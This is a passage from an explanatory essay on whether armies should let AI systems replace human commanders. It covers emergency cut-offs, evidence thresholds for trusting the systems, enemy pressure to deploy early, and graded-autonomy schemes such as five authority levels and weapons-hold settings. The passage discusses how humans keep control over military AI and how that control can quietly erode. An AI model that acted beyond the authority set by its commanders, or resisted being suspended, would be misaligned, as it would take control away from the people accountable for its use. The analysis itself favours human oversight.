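Someone must also be able to suspend the system in time to prevent harm. Annett and Giordano's 2025 article calls for cut-offs that work immediately and warnings that reach a person before harm occurs. It divides oversight among the designers, the commanders who set a mission's limits, and field supervisors who can halt the system. But stopping a plan halfway can be dangerous. If two battalions are already crossing a river, the supervisor has to hand their operation to someone who knows where they are and what they were going to do next.

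An army that replaces its commanders with AI still needs officers who can command without it. The army could test them by switching the AI off without warning during an exercise and measuring how long they take to regain control and what they lose in the meantime. If the officers do badly, the AI hasn't met the conditions for replacing commanders, however good its plans are.

### Whether this asks more of machines than of generals

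No human general has shown a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and no army requires 3,000 trials before promoting one. An advocate of replacement can call it a double standard to hold an AI to these requirements. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) similarly challenges objections to autonomous weapons that rest on machines not being human. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) proposes a much lower bar. It argues that a state must deploy autonomous weapons once they obey the laws of war as well as human-controlled systems, such as drones, do on average, partly because this would spare soldiers psychological harm and guilt.

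The objection is right that the standard should depend on how well people do. If assisted commanders cause a disaster in 1 operation in 500, the system should have to beat that rate, and showing that it does would take about 1,500 trials without a disaster. Demanding perfection would lead to more deaths. An army should also apply the limits on civilian harm to its human commanders.

Even if armies require the same level of performance from an AI as from an officer, they still have good reasons to demand more evidence about the AI. They have a longer record of how officers fail, and a shared system can repeat one error in every headquarters. People routinely expect stronger evidence from a drug company than from a cook for a similar reason, because the company sells the same pill to millions. Software is also far easier to test than an officer, since it can attempt 3,000 problems in simulation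 without getting tired or remembering the last one.

An AI that only matches the average commander wouldn't justify replacing all of them. If half of an army's commanders make errors in 5% of operations and the other half in 15%, an AI that makes errors in 10% would help the second group's soldiers but harm the first group's. The army would do better to keep its good commanders and give the others more help.

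*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* divides the burden of proof sensibly. Opponents of a ban have to show that the weapons can comply with the laws of war, and supporters have to establish their other reasons for a ban. Likewise, anyone who advocates replacing commanders with AI would have to prove the system's performance, and anyone who would still forbid a proven system would have to explain why.

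### If an enemy doesn't wait

A country that spends years on trials could end up with slower headquarters than an enemy that skips them. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* argues that adversaries are already building autonomous weapons and that the United States will field them however the public debate ends. Simpson and Müller reply to this kind of argument with the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, in which many states gave up anti-personnel landmines even though others might keep them. That precedent has weakened because several of Russia's neighbours have left the treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Inspectors would also find planning software much harder to detect than a minefield.

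Waiting to automate can do harm even without an enemy. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes 500 modeled scenarios in which introducing self-driving cars sooner, and letting them improve faster, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time.

But the alternative to a machine commander is a human commander who has the same software, while the alternative to a self-driving car is usually just a human driver. By waiting, the army loses only the difference between the machine commander and the human who has its software, which was 2 good decisions in 100 in the earlier figures. Suppose that replacement would lose 20 in 100 if the claim of superiority is false. Replacing the commander before the trials would then make sense only if the army were more than 91% sure of the claim (20 ÷ 22). In missile defence, leaving decisions to a human might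 lose 40 good decisions in 100, so the army would need to be only 33% sure (20 ÷ 60). The threat of a faster enemy therefore justifies early replacement only for some functions.

An enemy that replaces its commanders too early may also give its opponent an opening. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision support partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in the officer corps. The article concludes that this makes Chinese headquarters an inviting target for deception.

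### Proposals for graded authority

Several writers propose to vary a machine's authority with the situation. Annett and Giordano work at the National Defense University, a US military university, but write in their own names. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), they describe five levels:

| Level | What the system does | What people do | What the proposal requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and recommends | Decide directly | Active checking of the output |
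| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | Decide, relying partly on AI | Questioning of its assumptions |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Watch and intervene | Fixed points for review |
| 4. Conditional | Chooses and acts within set missions | Design and authorise beforehand | Built-in ethical limits and accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Directs itself in complex environments | Take no part at the moment of action | Testing before use and limits in doctrine |

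Commanders would move between levels according to the mission and its risks. The proposal lists escalation and loss of command clarity among the dangers of the top level.

The emphasis has also changed since 2025, when the argument was that choosing and attacking targets needed immediate human approval and that better judgment was worth some delay. *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by the same authors in Breaking Defense in May 2026, calls the rule that a human must approve lethal force "as obvious as it is wrong", because the software has already narrowed the choices by the time a person approves. It proposes building the commander's intent into the software beforehand as constraints and weights. It describes this with a formula from signal processing, in which a weighting function holds slow-changing aims steady while strengthening or damping quick reactions to events.

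A final veto can come too late. But the formula includes no method for engineers to turn a goal like "keep the town's hospital working" into a weight, and weights set before an operation can't cover a danger that nobody thinks of until it is under way. If the commander can't revise the weights during the operation, the AI has replaced her, because she makes her last decision before the operation starts.

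The American Mind would instead use an existing military system of three settings. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything it hasn't identified as friendly. A commander might allow "free" for ships in a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait and insist on "hold" in the middle of Tehran. Officers already understand these settings, and a named person answers for each choice. The settings are less useful for planning, because telling friend from enemy isn't the hard part of choosing between a bridge and a pontoon crossing.

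Both proposals leave a human in command of the machine. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* says, in the terms of Army doctrine, that a commander can delegate control to a machine and keep command. Neither the five levels nor the three settings include a figure for how much evidence should move a function up. An army could set one by requiring, say, 3,000 clean deliveries before a fuel planner moves from level 2 to level 4 in a given region. It would also need a rule for moving the planner back down. If the enemy began to ambush convoys in a new way, the planner would return to level 2, and officers would choose the roads until it had passed new trials.
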